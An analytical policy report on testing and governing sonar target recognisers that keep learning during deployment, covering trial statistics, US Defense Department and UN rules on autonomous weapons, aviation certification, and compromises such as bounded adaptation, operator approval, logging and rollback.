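Haigh lists a dozen goals that testers should evaluate, including the amount of data needed, computing effort, robustness, and whether the system can judge its own confidence. She does not give passing scores. For a ship's sonar, four properties seem most important.

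| Property | Possible measurement |
| --- | --- |
| Learning rate | Hours of sound needed to recover a set accuracy after a change |
| Stability | Largest fall below the frozen model's accuracy at any check |
| Retention | Accuracy on old targets after each update |
| Response to novelty | Share of unknown ships rejected, and examples needed to add one |

A trial could measure them as follows:

1. Fix the update rule, its settings and the pass marks before the trial.
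2. Assemble many streams of recordings from ships that the developers never used. Keep the clips in order, and include quiet weeks, a replaced hydrophone, unknown types of ship and a hostile vessel that stays nearby.
3. Run the adapting model and a frozen copy on the same streams.
4. Copy the adapting model at regular intervals and test each copy on labelled clips that it never learns from.
5. Count a stream as a failure if any copy misses a pass mark.

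Each stream counts as one trial, however many clips it contains. If 59 independent streams produce no failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of similar deployments would fail. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 streams without a failure. A year contains about 6.3 million five-second clips, so a computer that processes 1,000 clips a second could replay 299 year-long streams in about three weeks.

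Finding enough recordings would be harder. DeepShip has 609, and simulating 299 years would mean reusing them so often that the streams would no longer be independent. The trial would then test many sequences of traffic, but few ships and only one stretch of water.

The approval would also have to cover the exact software. EATA's accuracy on the same hard image streams differed about tenfold between two groups, so testing EATA in general would reveal little about a particular sonar that uses it.

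No trial could justify approval for all conditions. Jhawar and Wang proved that the same unlabelled evidence can require opposite actions, so every update rule fails in some situation. An approval would need to state which changes the trial covered. For example, the trial might have covered new hydrophones but not quieter submarines.

### Foreseeable effects

People who want weapons to keep a fixed model usually start from the law of armed conflict. A legal reviewer first has to decide whether forces could use the weapon lawfully at all. Then, before an attack, a commander has to distinguish military targets from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Both rely on evidence of how the weapon behaves, which becomes less relevant each time the weapon's recogniser changes.

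The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026 it urged states to keep the prohibitions in a draft UN text on these weapons (ICRC, 2026). It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, however reliable the recogniser is.

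China's 2018 position paper for the UN talks listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons, explicitly including learning. It called this feature "evolution", meaning that a device learns from its environment and extends its abilities beyond what people expected. Another feature is that nobody can stop the device once it has started. A later Chinese paper used much the same list to define unacceptable autonomous weapons. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, a learning weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition. A sonar that corrects for a new hydrophone would hardly count as "evolution" in this sense.

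Freezing a recogniser does not make its effects foreseeable in new conditions. For example, the US Air Force's experimental recogniser reported high confidence but was mostly wrong after its sensor and viewing angle changed. Supporters of freezing can reply that such a failure is at least reproducible. Engineers can run the same model on the same recording, find the fault and send one correction to every unit. Fifty adapting sonars soon contain fifty different models, each of which may need its own investigation. However, fifty sonars running the same frozen model will all miss the same things.

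### The American directive

Official rules and expert arguments show what institutions are willing to accept, but they contain no error rates, so they cannot establish whether an adapting recogniser performs better than a frozen one.

The main American rule is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It seems to be the latest version, although in July Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) called for an update to those definitions.

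The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover a buoy that only reports ships, but it does cover the recogniser in a homing missile. *Autonomous Target Acquisition (ATA) Tech Showcase* (Gray, 2023), a presentation from the US Air Force's research laboratory, classes much of the target recognition in munitions as semi-autonomous. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing but not the review by senior Pentagon officials that many autonomous weapons require.

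After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change must undergo suitable testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must also look for new "operating states", and the Pentagon's testing chief can order extra tests of each one. The directive does not mention learning during use. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". This probably refers to modes such as searching and tracking, since the directive also mentions a matrix of transitions between states, which nobody could draw up for every possible setting of a neural network. Read literally, however, the definition could include a network's parameters, and every update would then create a new state to test.

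An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that they fall outside the original approval. This rule can be read in two ways when a model adapts after approval. The model's later changes might be within the approval if officials approved the update rule, but a large enough change would be outside it if they approved a particular set of parameters. Adding a new type of target could require a review under either reading.

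The directive does not approve frozen models permanently either. The armed service that owns a weapon must monitor whether changes in the environment call for more testing. Developers of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review must also show, before it enters service, that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Both requirements favour fast retraining by people, and the tests required after a change are harder to carry out when a model updates itself every few minutes.

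### What the UN text restricts

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the treaty's group of government experts, directly addresses learning. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". They should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The draft would ban any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires.

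The effect of the clause on learning depends on what "mission parameters" means. It probably means the permitted types of target, the area, the duration and similar limits, not the parameters of a neural network. But a change to the network can alter a mission without changing its list of permitted targets. For example, a sensor with a contaminated prototype may accept the wrong target, such as a ferry, as a "warship" several times as often as before. The mission parameters would look unchanged, but more objects would be at risk. The rule on anticipating effects would cover this better than the clause on learning.

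The word "significantly" leaves a second gap, because many insignificant updates can add up to a significant one. A later version of the draft seems to have been stricter. In its 1 September 2026 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Human Rights Watch described the draft as assuring that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

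The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but governments interpret it differently. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye understands the paragraph to still permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, a recogniser could probably keep adapting as long as its orders stayed the same. Türkiye also stated that the text creates no new legal obligations.

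In November 2026, governments agreed to further talks on autonomous weapons. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future rules would be binding. Earlier that month, *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) found that the experts' text places few direct obligations on manufacturers, and called for continuous legal review of systems that change materially. Such review suits systems that operators retrain occasionally, but lawyers could not review every update to a sonar that makes 270 a day. They would have to review the update rule and its limits instead.

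### The aviation comparison

The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers models that learn before approval and stay fixed in service, but excludes online learning. Aviation authorities approve a defined design and then control changes to it, so a model that rewrites itself in flight would leave them without a fixed design to approve. A radar threshold that follows the noise by a fixed formula does not raise this problem.

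Aviation supports the case for freezing a system after approval where engineers can wait for an update and nobody is trying to deceive the sensor. Airliners land regularly, and nobody disguises the runways. A submerged sonar may be out of contact for months while its targets deliberately change. Waiting is riskier there, though a bad update may also do more harm.

### Approving limits in advance

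One compromise is to approve a range within which the sensor may adapt. This works well for a single rejection threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of clips the sonar rejects. On any set of test clips, it therefore wrongly rejects the most known ships at the lower limit of the range and wrongly accepts the most unknown ones at the upper limit. Testing the sonar at both limits bounds both error rates on those clips for every threshold in between.

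The same approach fails for a network. If 1,000 parameters can each vary between two limits, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of extreme values, or about 10³⁰¹. Even testing them all would not be enough, because the worst errors may lie between the extremes.

Engineers can instead limit the network's influence. Hu and colleagues, for example, give their adapting network a small, fixed vote. This limit applies no matter what the network has learned, and a reviewer can check it without testing any updates.

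Limits on how much a sensor can change meet much of the demand for foreseeable effects, but bounds from testing apply only to conditions like those in the tests. On the bearing recordings, a fixed upper limit made the method of Hu and colleagues reject many known bearings. Limits help less with Haigh's problem, because a sensor whose changes are small enough to test this way cannot learn a new radar.

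### Operator approval, logs and rollback

A person can approve each new class before the sensor uses it. This provides the human intervention called for in the UN draft, and the label will be reliable if the person has outside information. But a person who knows what made a sound still can't tell how adding the new class affects the older ones. Before asking for approval, the software could run the old and new classifiers on stored clips and report, for example, that 20 of 1,000 cargo ship clips are now classified as the new submarine. With 10,000 stored clips and the same computer as before, the check would take ten seconds per classifier, which would add little even to SensorMAX's five-minute retraining.

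However, the operator may not have the authority to approve a target for a weapon, because the American directive can require senior review for a substantially different set of targets. Even when people approve a class of targets, the weapon may determine which objects within it to engage. The chair of the UN talks recorded the understanding that such a weapon still counts as autonomous. Operators may also approve whatever the software proposes. The UN draft calls this automation bias and asks states to reduce it, but doesn't specify how.

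Logging takes few resources by comparison. If a classifier takes up one megabyte and changes after every 64 clips, a year of saved versions fills about 100 gigabytes. Investigators could then find the exact version that made a mistake, so freezing the model would lose much of its advantage for investigations. They would still have to recover the sensor or receive its records.

Rolling back to an earlier version limits how long an error lasts, but it can't reverse an attack. It also depends on a person or a monitor detecting the error, and label-free monitors detect only some errors. Like a reset, rollback also discards any good corrections made since the earlier version.

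### Sensing without engagement

Another compromise lets a sensor adapt when it searches for and reports targets, but requires a frozen model or a person to confirm each target before an attack. A wrong update would then cause a false report instead of a wrong attack, as long as the confirmation catches the error.

It is unclear which sensors legally count as part of an autonomous weapon. The UN report describes such a weapon as any weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator's intervention. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that this wording might include sensors in a network merely because they can contribute to an attack. On that reading, an adapting sonar that feeds data to a network containing an autonomous weapon could need a legal review as part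 of that weapon. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated, which would more clearly have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old.

The protection also depends on how independent the confirmation is. Suppose the adapting sensor wrongly reports 5 per cent of civilian ships as targets, and the frozen model would wrongly confirm 2 per cent of all civilian ships. If their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of civilian ships pass both checks. If the two models learned from the same recordings and make the same mistakes, up to 2 per cent could pass, in which case the adapting sensor would add no protection. A person's confirmation may not be independent either if they see the sensor's label before the evidence.

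Confirmation by a frozen model can't catch missed targets. If the sonar adapts until it treats a submarine's sound as background noise, it sends no report, and the frozen model never receives the clip.
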